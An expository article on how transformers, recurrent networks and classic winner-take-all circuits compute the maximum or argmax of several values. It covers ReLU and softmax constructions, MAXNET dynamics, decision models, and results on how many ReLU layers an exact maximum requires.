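# How transformers and recurrent networks pick the largest of several values

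## What it means for a network to pick a maximum

A neural network is a program made of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs are good enough. Many networks are used to choose among options. A language model must pick one next word from tens of thousands, and a game-playing network must pick one legal move. Usually the network gives each candidate a score, and some mechanism then picks a winner from the scores. Ordinary code can do this with a loop of a few lines, but a network has to do it with additions, multiplications and a handful of fixed functions.

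A transformer processes all the items in a sequence in parallel and moves information between them through a mechanism called attention. A recurrent network processes the items one at a time and carries a state forward from step to step. Both have to find the largest value, but they have different components for doing so.

### Max, argmax and winner-take-all

For the scores 2, 5, 1 and 4, the max is 5, the largest value. The argmax is 2, because the 5 is in the second position. The gap, or the difference between the two highest scores, is 1. Networks usually represent an argmax as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the position of the largest value and zeros everywhere else. Here that vector is (0, 1, 0, 0).

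Winner-take-all leaves only the candidate with the highest score active. On this list the result is (0, 1, 0, 0), or (0, 5, 0, 0) if the winner keeps its own value. With k winners, the top k candidates stay active, so k = 2 gives (0, 1, 0, 1). Maass gives the exact condition in *Neural Computation with Winner-Take-All as the only Nonlinear Operation*: a candidate's output is 1 when at most k − 1 inputs are strictly larger than its own. Only one score is larger than 4, so the candidate with score 4 has output 1 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 1.

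Argmax needs a convention for ties. If the 4 is changed to a 5, the max is still 5, but the argmax no longer has a single answer. Maass's condition gives both fives a 1, even for k = 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) lets the lowest position win. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses three rules: all the attention goes to the leftmost winner, all of it goes to the rightmost, or the tied winners share it equally. The choice matters because ties are the one case where a network cannot compute argmax as defined.

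### The parts a selector is made from

The simplest part is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. That is already a small maximum, since ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, shows how to get from there to the larger of any two numbers. Start with the rule "if a ≥ b, return a; otherwise return b". Subtract b from both outcomes, and the rule becomes "if a − b ≥ 0, return a − b; otherwise return 0", which is exactly ReLU(a − b). Then add b back:

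max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

The formula b + ReLU(a − b) gives the exact maximum in every case. For a = 5 and b = 4 it gives 4 + ReLU(1) = 5, for a = 2 and b = 5 it gives 5 + ReLU(−3) = 5, and for two fours it gives 4 + ReLU(0) = 4. The network must carry b past the ReLU unchanged, either with a connection that skips the layer or with two extra units, because b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) for any b.

A recurrent network computes each new state by applying the same function to the old state and the next input. If that function is the pairwise formula, with m for the state and x for the input, the update is m ← m + ReLU(x − m), and the state is a running maximum, the largest value so far. For example, if the state starts at 2 and the inputs are 5, 1 and 4, the state changes to 5 after the first input and stays there.

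Softmax takes a whole list at once. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which leaves positive weights that sum to one. Before doing so one can divide every score by a number T, the temperature:

weight of item i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

The table gives the weights for the list above at three temperatures, and the weighted average of the four scores at each.

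| Temperature | Weights on 2, 5, 1, 4 | Weighted average of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.223, 0.302, 0.202, 0.273 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0.035, 0.696, 0.013, 0.256 | 4.59 |
| 0.25 | <0.001, 0.982, <0.001, 0.018 | 4.98 |

The average comes close to the mean of the list, which is 3, at a high temperature and close to the maximum at a low one. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the candidates, and no weight reaches exactly 0 or 1. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to all four scores leaves the weights the same, a property derived in the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024).

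Softmax returns weights over positions, so it is a soft version of argmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that "softargmax" would be the proper term, but kept the usual one. They also proved that, when scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on any one item shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer.

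Transformers use softmax inside the attention head. The network holds a vector (a row of numbers) for each input token (a word or a piece of one). The head multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to compute a query vector for the position that is gathering information, and a key vector and a value vector for each token that position may draw on. Each token's score is the dot product of the query and the token's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. Many versions also divide the scores by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which acts as a fixed temperature.

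Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote an attention head's computation as two separable parts. The query and key matrices act only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines how much each position attends to every other position. The value matrix and the matrix that writes the head's result back into the network also act only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what an attended token adds to the output. If one runs an attention-only model, records the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen, the second run computes a linear function of the tokens.

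In an attention head that selects a maximum, the QK circuit has to give larger items higher scores. The OV circuit has to pass on the largest item's value if the task is to return the max, or its position or identity if the task is to return the argmax. A wrong answer can come from a fault in either circuit.

Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, an idealised version that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring item or items. As the temperature goes to zero, softmax approaches the form of hard attention in which tied items share the weight equally. Cotterell and colleagues state this limit as an argmax in which the lowest position wins ties, but their own two-item calculation gives one half to each item when the scores are equal.

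### Why ties are an obstacle

ReLU, softmax, addition and multiplication are all continuous, which means that a small enough change in the input changes the output by as little as one likes. Any network that combines them is therefore continuous too, but argmax is not. The appendix of *Artificial Rosetta Stone* (2026), a paper on reconstructing raga melodies, gives about the smallest possible example. It has one input number u and two candidates, with scores u and −u. The first candidate wins at u = 0.01 and the second wins at u = −0.01. The one-hot answers remain completely different however close together the two inputs are, as long as they are on opposite sides of zero.

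The max of the same two scores is 0.01 in both cases. The pairwise formula computes it as −u + ReLU(2u), which equals the absolute value of u and is therefore continuous. In Huybrechs's account of if-then rules, a ReLU network can carry out such a rule only if both outcomes agree at the point where the condition flips. A rule that returns the larger of a and b meets this requirement because the condition flips when a = b, but a rule that returns the larger value's position does not, because positions 1 and 2 still differ at that point.

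A continuous network can still get the position right for scores that are far enough apart. Write d for a − b, choose a large weight K, and compute

ReLU(K·d + ½) − ReLU(K·d − ½)

The result is exactly 0 when b leads by at least 1/(2K) and exactly 1 when a leads by at least that much. In between, it rises linearly and equals ½ at a tie. With K = 10, the result is exactly 0 or 1 for any gap of 0.05 or more. A larger K narrows the range of gaps that give intermediate values but cannot eliminate it. Yang and colleagues use a ramp of the same shape after soft attention to turn everything below ¼ into 0 and everything above ¾ into 1.

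Softmax blurs in a smoother way, and *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) gives a bound on how much. For n items with a single winner, every weight is within ε of the one-hot answer if the temperature is at most

gap / (ln(n − 1) − ln ε)

With four items, a gap of 1 and an error of 0.01, the highest permitted temperature is about 0.175. It shrinks in proportion to the gap, so a gap of 0.1 requires 0.0175, and at a tie no temperature above zero is low enough. Near a tie, the output is a blend of the top two candidates. At temperature 0.175, for example, candidates that differ by 0.01 get weights of roughly 0.51 and 0.49. This does little harm if the head passes on the values themselves, because the blend lies between two nearly equal numbers and is close to the max. If the head passes on positions or names, the blend is a mixture of two different answers.

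Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that more computing time helps a mechanism decide only if there is no deadline. The title refers to the old problem of a donkey that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport's principle is that no mechanism can make a discrete decision within a bounded length of time if the decision is based on an input with a continuous range of values. If the donkey's position after an hour depends continuously on where it started, and some starting points lead to the left bale and some to the right, then others in between must lead to neither. Lamport adds that randomly jostling the donkey does not help, since this is as likely to push it into the undecided range as out of it.

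The argument also applies to a recurrent network. After a fixed number of steps, its state is a continuous function of the input, so some inputs near a tie leave it without a clear winner. If it runs until there is a clear winner, no fixed number of steps is enough for every input. In practice the wait may be short. Lamport points out that the chance that a well-designed electronic circuit has still not settled falls exponentially with time.

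Two ways around the obstacle remain. One is to keep near-ties out of the input. Digital computers mostly do this, because the voltages they test lie in one of two separate ranges. Tasks on whole numbers also avoid near-ties, since different whole numbers are at least 1 apart. The other way is to use a component whose output jumps, such as a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if its input reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. Maass builds winner-take-all from these gates, using one for each pair of candidates to test which is larger and one for each candidate to count its wins. Four candidates need 6 + 4 = 10 gates, and Maass proved that no feedforward circuit of threshold gates (one without loops) can use fewer. However, training usually works by following slopes, and a step is flat everywhere except at the jump, where its slope is undefined. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* gives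 this as the reason steps are hard to use in trained networks. Often the jump happens outside the network, in ordinary code that picks the highest of the final scores.

### Comparing, testing against a threshold, recalling

A network can output the best option without comparing the candidates with one another, for example by testing each score against a fixed threshold or recalling a stored answer. The term "learned comparison" covers only trained mechanisms whose choice depends on the candidates' scores relative to one another.

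An attention head whose QK circuit gives larger numbers higher scores is an example of comparison. In the list 2, 5, 1, 4, the 5 gets most of the attention weight because it is larger than the other three numbers, and it would lose most of that weight if a 9 were added to the list.

A threshold method could give each candidate its own unit, which switches on when that candidate's score is at least 4.5. On the same list, only the second unit switches on. This is the correct answer, but only by luck, because none of the four units receives any information about the others. On 2, 4, 1, 3 no unit switches on, and on 6, 5, 1, 4 two do.

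Elhage and colleagues describe a model that works by recall. The smallest model they consider has no attention, so its scores for the next token depend only on the current token. The best it can do is store how often each token follows each other token. Given "Barack", it gives a high score to "Obama" because that pair was common in the training text. A network that picks the largest of four single digits could also work by recall, since there are only 10,000 such lists and a large enough network could store the answer to every one.

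Even the "Barack" model ends in a softmax, which compares the score of "Obama" with the scores of all the other tokens. Every standard language model has a softmax at its output, whatever it has learned. Attention heads also have a softmax built into their architecture, and training supplies the scores that go into it. The presence of a softmax is therefore little evidence that a network has learned to pick the largest of several values. That depends on whether training has produced scores that follow the quantity being compared, for the candidates actually present in the input.

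## Networks whose units inhibit one another until one stays active

Networks that pick a maximum are decades older than the transformer, and the simplest need no training. The designer gives each candidate one unit, sets that unit's starting activity to the candidate's score, and connects the units so that each active one inhibits the others. The strongest unit receives the least inhibition, so its lead grows until it is the only one still active. The idea comes from biology. *Bayesian Integration of Information Using Top-Down Modulated Winner-Take-All Networks* (van der Himst, Bagheriye and Kwisthout, 2023) describes the usual circuit as a layer of excitatory neurons that share a population of inhibitory ones. Whenever a neuron in the layer fires, the inhibitory population inhibits the whole layer.

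### MAXNET, step by step

Lippmann (1987), in *An Introduction to Computing with Neural Nets*, used a network called MAXNET as the last stage of a pattern classifier. The first stage compares the input with each stored example and gives the example a matching score. MAXNET starts from these scores and iterates until only one unit has a positive output. Leung (2007), in *Fixed Weight Competitive Nets*, gives the update rule:

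xᵢ ← ReLU(xᵢ − ε · Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ)

Each unit keeps its own activity and loses a fraction ε of everyone else's. With ε = 0.3 and starting activities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the run goes like this:

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.570 | 0.440 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.357 | 0.138 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1 the third unit's activity would be 0.3 − 0.3 × 1.7 = −0.21, which the ReLU turns into zero. It then stays at zero, because the other units can only subtract from it. The second unit stays active until step 5.

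Two quantities explain the rest of the run. While units 1 and 2 are both active, their difference d and their sum s change as follows:

new d = (x₁ − εx₂) − (x₂ − εx₁) = (1 + ε) · d

new s = (x₁ − εx₂) + (x₂ − εx₁) = (1 − ε) · s

The difference grows by 30% per step and the sum shrinks by 30%. The weaker unit's activity is (s − d)/2, so it reaches zero when the difference catches up with the sum. After step 1 the difference is 0.13 and the sum is 1.01. Three steps later they are 0.286 and 0.346, and one more step takes the difference past the sum. In general, two active units need the smallest whole number of steps k for which

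k ≥ ln(s/d) / ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))

Settling time therefore depends on the logarithm of the gap. For ε = 0.3, making the gap ten times smaller adds about 3.7 steps. Two units that start at 0.9 and 0.8 settle in 5 steps, 0.9 and 0.89 take 9, and 0.9 and 0.899 take 13. The network illustrates Lamport's principle, since settling time has no upper bound as the gap shrinks. At an exact tie, both units fade towards zero and the run never ends. Leung assumes that exact ties do not happen and leaves them to "special precautions".

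MAXNET identifies the unit with the largest score (the argmax) but does not preserve the score itself. The winner above starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.307, and in the run that starts from 0.9 and 0.899, the winner ends at 0.024. The maximum value has to be read from the winner's original score.

The right ε depends on the scores, which the designer does not know in advance. In the three-unit example, any ε from 0.667 to just under 0.818 would silence both losers in one step, but 0.818 or more would silence the winner too. Leung reports a textbook limit of 1/M for M units and derives 1/(M − 1) as a slightly faster choice. Both values shrink as the list gets longer, and weaker inhibition takes more steps. For small ε, two close rivals need about ln(s/d)/(2ε) steps, which is (M/2) · ln(s/d) when ε = 1/M. If the scores 0.9 and 0.8 are placed among 98 candidates with a score of zero and ε is 0.01,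 the contest that took 5 steps takes 142.

### Signal functions that produce a single winner

MAXNET gets its winner from subtraction and a floor at zero. Mutual inhibition does not always produce one. Grossberg (1973), in *Contour Enhancement, Short Term Memory, and Constancies in Reverberating Neural Networks*, studied on-center off-surround networks, in which each cell excites itself and inhibits the others. What happens in them depends on the signal function f, which converts a unit's activity into the signal it sends. In a common version of the equation, activity decays at rate A and cannot exceed a ceiling B:

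dxᵢ/dt = −A·xᵢ + (B − xᵢ)·f(xᵢ) − xᵢ·Σⱼ≠ᵢ f(xⱼ)

To see who wins, divide each activity by the total, which gives each unit a share Xᵢ. The decay terms cancel and what remains is

dXᵢ/dt = B·Xᵢ·(g(xᵢ) − ḡ), where g(x) = f(x)/x

and ḡ is the average of g over all units, weighted by their shares. A unit's share grows when its own g is above this average.

If f is linear, g is the same for every unit and the shares never change, so the network keeps its starting pattern and does not select a unit. If f grows more slowly than linearly, as a square root does, g is highest for the weakest units, and their shares grow until all units are equal. Only a function that grows faster than linearly, such as x², gives the strongest unit the highest g. That unit's share then grows until it holds the whole total, provided that the total does not decay to zero first.

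For example, three units might start with activities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If f(x) = x², then g(x) = x and the weighted average of g is 0.77. Units 1 and 2 are both above the average, so at first both gain share at the expense of unit 3. Unit 2 starts to lose share only once the average has risen past its own activity. If f is the square root, the average is about 1.20 and only unit 3, with a g of 1.83, is above it, so the weakest unit gains share. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, grows faster than linearly at low activity and slower than linearly at high activity, so it can silence the weak units and still leave several strong ones active.

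### Accumulators and attractors

MAXNET receives its scores once, at the start, and gets no further input. Psychologists and neuroscientists usually want to explain a harder case, in which the evidence for each option is noisy and arrives over time. *Disentangling Decision Models* (2014) compares theories of this case and sorts them by whether the options compete or are processed independently, and by whether the criterion for stopping is relative or absolute. In an independent race, each unit adds up its own evidence without affecting the others, and the first to reach a fixed threshold wins.

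The leaky competing accumulator of Usher and McClelland (2001), in *The time course of perceptual choice*, adds competition. Each unit accumulates its own evidence, leaks a fraction λ of what it holds, and loses activity in proportion β to the activity of the others. Noise is added throughout, and activity cannot go below zero. For two active units, leaving out the noise, the difference and the sum again separate:

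rate of change of the difference = gap in the evidence + (β − λ) · difference

rate of change of the sum = total evidence − (β + λ) · sum

The first line gives three regimes. If leak is stronger than inhibition, the difference levels off and old evidence gradually loses its effect. If the two are equal, the difference is an exact running total of the evidence for one option over the other, which matches the classical diffusion model of choice. If inhibition is stronger, the difference grows exponentially, as it does in MAXNET, and early evidence counts for more than late evidence.

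Wang's 2002 attractor model produces a similar contest in simulated spiking neurons. Two pools of neurons, one for each option, excite themselves and drive a common pool of inhibitory neurons. An attractor is a state that a network returns to after a small disturbance, and this network has one for each choice. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012) noted that the leaky competing accumulator can, at certain parameter values, approximate the computations of several other models of choice, including Wang's.

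A saddle point, a state that draws activity in from some directions and pushes it away in others, lies between the two attractors. MAXNET also has one, at the point where all activities are zero. The two units move towards it as the sum of their activities shrinks, and away from it as the difference grows. A near-tie takes so long and leaves the winner so weak because the activities pass very close to the saddle before moving off to one side. Roach, Churchland and Engel (2023), in *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits*, found that the wiring of the inhibitory neurons can make the saddle more or less stable. In their model, the specificity of the inhibitory outputs sets the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

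### Many options and noisy scores

These models mostly deal with a handful of options. Kriener, Chaudhuri and Fiete (2020), in *Robust parallel decision-making in neural circuits with nonlinear inhibition*, asked what happens with thousands. Their standard network has N units that follow

τ · dxᵢ/dt + xᵢ = ReLU(α·xᵢ − β·Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ + bᵢ + noise)

Here τ is a unit's time constant, α is the strength of its self-excitation, β is the strength of inhibition, and bᵢ is the true score of option i. A unit's effective leak is 1 − α, so the condition for a single winner, β > 1 − α, again means that inhibition must exceed the leak. Because the input stays on, the winner settles at its score divided by 1 − α, so this network, unlike MAXNET, gives the max as well as the argmax.

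With exact scores, a program that inspects N options one by one takes time proportional to N, and a perfectly parallel method takes a time that does not depend on N. Noise makes both slower because they must average each score over time. With 1,000 options, 999 rivals could overtake the best one by chance, so each such error must be about a hundred times rarer than with 10 options to keep the total error the same. The chance of an error falls exponentially with the time spent averaging, so the extra time grows only as log N. A serial method therefore needs time proportional to N log N, and an ideal parallel one needs time proportional to log N.

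The standard network misses this target whichever way one sets the inhibition. One option is to make each connection weaker as the list grows, as in MAXNET, with β proportional to 1/N. When N is large, the settling time is then proportional to

N · ln(1 + b/(2·gap))

where b is the common score of all the losing options. Going from a gap of 10% of b to a gap of 1% multiplies the time by 2.2, and doubling the number of options doubles it. The network is very accurate at large N if the noise is below a critical level. But it is no faster than checking exact scores one at a time, and α has to lie in a narrow range below 1 that shrinks as N grows.

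The other option is to keep β fixed. Without noise this works perfectly, and the settling time does not depend on N. With noise, a large enough network never produces a winner. In one simulation with fixed β, Kriener and colleagues found no winner among 40 units.

The ReLU causes this by removing the negative half of the noise. If a unit's input averages zero and fluctuates with standard deviation σ, its rectified value averages about 0.4σ. Every losing unit therefore keeps slightly inhibiting the others. This hardly matters in a small network, but the total inhibition grows with N until it suppresses the best candidate too.

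Kriener and colleagues' remedy is to let a unit inhibit the others only while its activity is above a second threshold, θ. All the units inhibit one another strongly at first, but the less active ones drop below θ and stop inhibiting the others, so the most active unit can increase its lead. In simulations, this network reached 99% accuracy in a time that grew as log N for N options, about three times the ideal. With a suitable fixed setting, it stayed accurate with thousands of options, because having more active units increases inhibition, which slows settling and gives the network longer to average out the noise.

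People show the same behaviour. Hick's law holds that the time needed to choose among a small number N of alternatives grows as log(N + 1). Merkel ran such experiments in 1885 using the numerals 1–5 and I–V, as *Hick's Law in a Stochastic Race Model* recounts. Independent accumulators with a fixed threshold do not reproduce the law. As options are added, their decision time stays the same and their accuracy drops, unless someone raises the threshold by hand for each N. The classical explanation is that people narrow the options down by repeated halving, which would take log N steps even if the options were perfectly clear. If noise is the reason, as Kriener and colleagues think, the effect should disappear when the options are clear enough or the person has practised enough. They cite some studies that support this.

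An accumulator can also get there by another route. In a model that Kriener and colleagues name after Bogacz and Gurney, the network stops when

yᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

reaches a fixed level for the leading option, where yᵢ is the evidence collected for option i. This expression is the logarithm of the option's softmax weight, so the rule amounts to "stop once one option has enough of the softmax". With N equal options each weight is 1/N, and a longer list automatically starts further from the stopping point. This model was 2 to 2.5 times as fast as the network with thresholded inhibition at the same accuracy.

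All these scaling results hold the gap between the two largest scores fixed as N grows, which makes every network look better at handling long lists. If N scores are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/(N + 1), so the shrinking gap alone makes longer lists harder.

### Breaking ties with random firing

When the gap is zero, the networks above have only noise to amplify. Lynch, Musco and Parter (2019) mainly study this case in *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*. In their problem, n inputs fire at the same rate, and the network must settle on any one of them. Their bounds therefore do not establish how fast a network can find the largest of several different scores.

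One network of this kind has n outputs and two inhibitory neurons. Its neurons fire at random, with a probability that rises with the excitation they receive. When several outputs fire, both inhibitors respond, and the strong inhibition makes some of the outputs stop firing at random. When exactly one output fires, only one inhibitor responds. This weaker inhibition keeps the silent outputs silent but doesn't stop the active one, which also excites itself. If roughly half the active outputs stop firing each round, 1,000 of them are down to one after about ten rounds, which is consistent with the proven average of order log n steps.

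A single inhibitor is not enough, since it would have to both eliminate contenders quickly and hold the final state steady. With about log n inhibitors, the average time no longer grows with n, because the network can match its inhibition more finely to the number of contenders. An earlier paper, *Computational Tradeoffs in Biological Neural Networks* (Lynch, Musco and Parter, 2016), covers the numbers of inhibitors in between.

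With two inhibitors, the network of Lynch and colleagues can reduce its probability of failure to any δ above zero in order log n · log(1/δ) steps.

### What one competitive stage can compute

Competition between units can be a building block for other computations, as well as a way of reading out scores. *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All* (Maass, 2000) shows that one k-winner-take-all gate, applied to weighted sums of the inputs, can replace any two-layer circuit of threshold gates that has a single output, except on a negligible set of borderline inputs. The weights in those sums can all be positive.

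A threshold gate's test can be rewritten as a comparison between two sums with positive weights. For example, 2a − 3b ≥ 1 is equivalent to 2a ≥ 3b + 1, which moves the negative weight to the other side and makes it positive. To handle many gates together, Maass adds terms to both sides of each comparison so that one common sum is compared with a separate sum for each gate, and wins exactly when that gate would output 1. Whether the common sum is among the top few then depends on how many gates output 1, which is the count the second layer needs. With a soft winner-take-all gate, whose output reflects a sum's rank, the same design can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain.

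Maass's lower bound for threshold gates also applies to circuits with loops, because a looped circuit of s gates that runs for t steps can do no more than a loop-free circuit of s·t gates. Picking the winner among 1,000 inputs takes at least 500,500 threshold gates without loops, so a looped circuit of 10,000 gates needs at least 51 steps. Maass contrasts this with analog chips, including one that finds an approximate winner with two transistors per input, and takes the contrast as evidence that sideways connections between analog units add computing power. The comparison is a little unfair, because the bound is for threshold circuits that get every near-tie right, while the chips only approximate the answer.

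### Built-in competition and learned competition

Several components of modern networks are designed to select among values. Max pooling returns the largest value in each group. Top-k is winner-take-all with k winners, which keep their own values. A softmax linear unit, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022 to make individual units easier to interpret, multiplies each value by its own softmax weight. For the list 2, 5, 1, 4, it returns about (0.07, 3.48, 0.01, 1.02), so the smaller values shrink toward zero without reaching it.

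Training changes only the numbers that go into these components, as it does with the softmax in an attention head. In the circuits that van der Himst and colleagues describe, the designer builds in the inhibition by which an active neuron keeps the others from firing. A learning rule then makes whichever neuron fires more likely to fire for the same input next time, so each neuron comes to specialise in one kind of input.

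Xie, Hahnloser and Seung, in *Learning winner-take-all competition between groups of neurons in lateral inhibitory networks*, come closer to learned competition. Given a list of groups of neurons, which may overlap, they use a formula to set the inhibition so that whole groups compete to be active. The formula can be read as a simple learning rule, so the pattern of inhibition could come from experience, but the network is still built to compete through inhibition.

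Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added lateral inhibition and six other mechanisms to a small feedforward network to see which would help it generalise sooner after memorising its training data. Homeostasis, which regulates how active each neuron is, helped most. Lateral inhibition was among the mechanisms with smaller or less consistent effects. Neither of the two tasks required finding a maximum, so the result has little bearing on networks that need to find one.

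Competition can also arise without anyone designing it. A plain recurrent layer computes x ← ReLU(W·x + input), where W is a matrix of adjustable weights. If W has 1 on the diagonal and −ε everywhere else, and the layer receives no input after the start, the layer is MAXNET. Training could therefore produce mutual inhibition by adjusting W. Researchers have found inhibition between options in recurrent networks trained on two-choice decisions and in one trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban.

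## Feedforward ReLU layers that compute a maximum exactly

MAXNET takes longer when the gap is small, but a feedforward network always takes as many steps as it has layers. It can still return the exact maximum of any list, including lists with ties. The number of layers needed was an open question until October 2026.

### A tournament in rounds

The obvious design is a knockout tournament. The network takes the larger number of each pair, pairs up the winners, and repeats until one number is left. Each round uses the pairwise formula from the first section and takes one hidden layer, a layer of ReLU units between the input and the output. Without connections that skip a layer, the formula needs three units:

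max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

On the list 2, 5, 1, 4 the nine units have these values:

| Hidden layer | Units | Values | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(2 − 5), ReLU(5), ReLU(−5) | 0, 5, 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
| 1 | ReLU(1 − 4), ReLU(4), ReLU(−4) | 0, 4, 0 | 0 + 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 2 | ReLU(5 − 4), ReLU(4), ReLU(−4) | 1, 4, 0 | 1 + 4 − 0 = 5 |

The units of the next layer compute the larger value of each pair as a weighted sum of three outputs, since in general no single unit outputs that value.

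A ReLU network that finds the maximum of n numbers by a tournament of pairwise comparisons uses log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022), in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, showed that it needs fewer than 6n − 3 units. By their formula, 1,000 numbers take 10 hidden layers and 3,001 units. All the weights can be −1, 0 or 1.

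### The conjecture that this depth is necessary

In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no ReLU network with fewer hidden layers can compute the maximum exactly, however wide it is. Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, and Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that any such function of n inputs is a signed sum of maxima of n + 1 terms. A depth that is enough to compute the maximum of n + 1 terms is therefore enough to compute any of these functions.

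Mukherjee and Basu proved in 2017 that one hidden layer is too few to compute the maximum of even three numbers exactly. The output of a first-layer unit bends by the same amount everywhere on the plane where its input is zero. The maximum of a, b and c bends on the plane a = b only where c is smaller than both, and a sum of first-layer units cannot produce a bend that covers only part of a plane.

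Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture in 2023 for networks with integer weights. Such networks can compute the maximum of n values with K hidden layers exactly when n is at most 2ᴷ, so none can be shallower than the tournament. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert extended the argument to fractional weights in 2025. If some prime p divides none of the denominators, the network needs at least logₚ n hidden layers. The denominators of decimal fractions have no prime factors other than 2 and 5, so p = 3 gives a bound of log₃ n.

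With unrestricted weights the conjecture is false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, found a network with two hidden layers for five numbers, where a tournament needs three. The trick is to add pairwise maxima together before comparing them again:

max(a, c) + max(a, d) = max(2a, a + c, a + d, c + d)

Two comparisons and an addition give the largest of four sums, so the second layer can take more combinations into account than a tournament would. Their formula for five numbers is half of a signed sum of nine such second-layer terms. For the list 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 the terms are

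10 + 7 + 7 + 9 + 7 − 7 − 9 − 7 − 7 = 10

and half of that is 5. The 10 is twice the largest number, and the other eight terms cancel in pairs. By reusing the formula inside itself, Bakaev and colleagues brought the depth for n numbers down to log₃(n − 2), rounded up, plus one. That is 8 hidden layers for 1,000 numbers.

Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, searched for longer formulas by computer. Each of their candidate terms compares one sum of pairwise maxima with another. Since the maximum does not depend on order, they averaged each term over all orderings of the list, and then only had to check a formula on sorted lists, where the maximum is the last entry. This reduced the search to a finite system of linear equations, which they solved in exact fractions for lists of up to twelve numbers. Wang and Basu (2026),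 in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently reached lists of eight. The table shows how many numbers each construction handles.

| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Ruess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

### An explicit network for six numbers

A formula that comes out of such a search is usually hard to check by hand. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives one for six numbers that a reader can verify on paper. Place the numbers x₀ to x₅ at the corners of a hexagon and count the indices modulo 6, so that x₆ is x₀ again. The formula uses twelve pairwise maxima: μᵢ = max(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for each edge, and δᵥ = max(xᵥ₋₁, xᵥ₊₁) for the two neighbours of each corner. If M is the largest of the six numbers, then

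12·M = 2·(μ₀ + μ₁ + … + μ₅) + the signed sum of 39 absolute values |F|

where the combinations F are as follows, with j and v running from 0 to 5 and k from 0 to 2:

| F | Number of terms | Sign of \|F\| |
|---|---|---|
| 2(μⱼ − μⱼ₊₂) | 6 | + |
| μₖ₊₂ + μₖ₊₅ − μₖ₊₁ − μₖ₊₄ | 3 | + |
| μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ − μₖ₊₄ − μₖ₊₅ | 3 | − |
| μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₅ − μₖ₊₂ − μₖ₊₄ | 3 | − |
| δᵥ − μᵥ − μᵥ₊₁ + μᵥ₊₃ | 6 | + |
| δᵥ − μᵥ₋₁ − μᵥ₋₂ + μᵥ₊₂ | 6 | + |
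| δᵥ − μᵥ₋₁ − μᵥ₊₁ + μᵥ₊₃ | 6 | − |
| δᵥ − μᵥ − μᵥ₋₂ + μᵥ₊₂ | 6 | − |

If the values around the hexagon are 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 and 0, the edges contribute 46, the terms with a plus sign contribute 42, and the terms with a minus sign contribute 28. The result is (46 + 42 − 28)/12 = 5.

The network has 17 units in its first hidden layer, which supply the pairwise maxima, and 41 in its second. Since |F| = 2·ReLU(F) − F, each F needs only one second-layer unit. The −F terms combine into a single sum of edge maxima, and two more units pass that sum to the output. All the biases are zero, and every weight is a multiple of 1/6. A tournament for six numbers takes one more layer but only 17 units in total.

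### Two hidden layers for a list of any length

In *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in October that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of n values exactly, for every n. Combined with Wang and Sun's result, this means that a network with two hidden layers can exactly reproduce any ReLU network, however deep. AI models did part of the mathematics, including Claude Opus 5.5, which proposed the concrete pieces for one of the paper's two proofs and later formalised that proof in the proof checker Lean.

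The proof replaces functions with shapes. The maximum of three numbers becomes the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The dot products of the list (2, 5, 1) with these corners are 2, 5 and 1, and no other point of the triangle gives more than 5. The maximum is therefore the largest dot product between the list and any point of the triangle. For four numbers the shape is a tetrahedron, and for n numbers it is a simplex, the equivalent with n corners.

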